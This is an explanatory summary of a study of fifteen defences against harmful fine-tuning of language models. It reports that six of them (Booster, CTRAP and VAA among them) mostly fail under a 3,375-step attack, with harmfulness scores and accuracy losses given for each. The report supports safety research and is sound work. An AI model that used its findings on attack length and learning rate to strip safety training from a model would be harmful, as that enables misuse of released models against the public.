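The simulated attack has to be short because the defender repeats it throughout training. Two such defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning. The real attacker can take thousands of steps, and chooses the number after seeing the released model.

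Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that all of them assume a limited attacker. Some simulate a short attack. Others protect against small changes to the weights or activations, remove harmful information from the activations, or make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behaviour. The researchers then tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran the same attack for 3,375 steps at three learning rates and measured the model at 21 points along the way.

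All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 against its 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first third of the attack, over about the same stretch as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did little to delay the rise.

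Some attacks also damaged the model, which makes it less useful to the attacker. The defence CTRAP is meant to cause such damage. But when Zephyr-7B with CTRAP was attacked at the highest learning rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its average accuracy on four standard tests fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. Accuracy fell further on Qwen3-8B with the defence VAA, from 45.5% to 25.5%, and harmfulness ended at 0.241.

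VAA on Zephyr-7B was the clearest exception to the general failure. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence had already removed much of the model's ability before the attack. Its accuracy at release was 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Each run also used only one random seed and one set of harmful examples. Zloczower and colleagues point out that 3,375 steps is a finite budget, so a longer attack might succeed here too.
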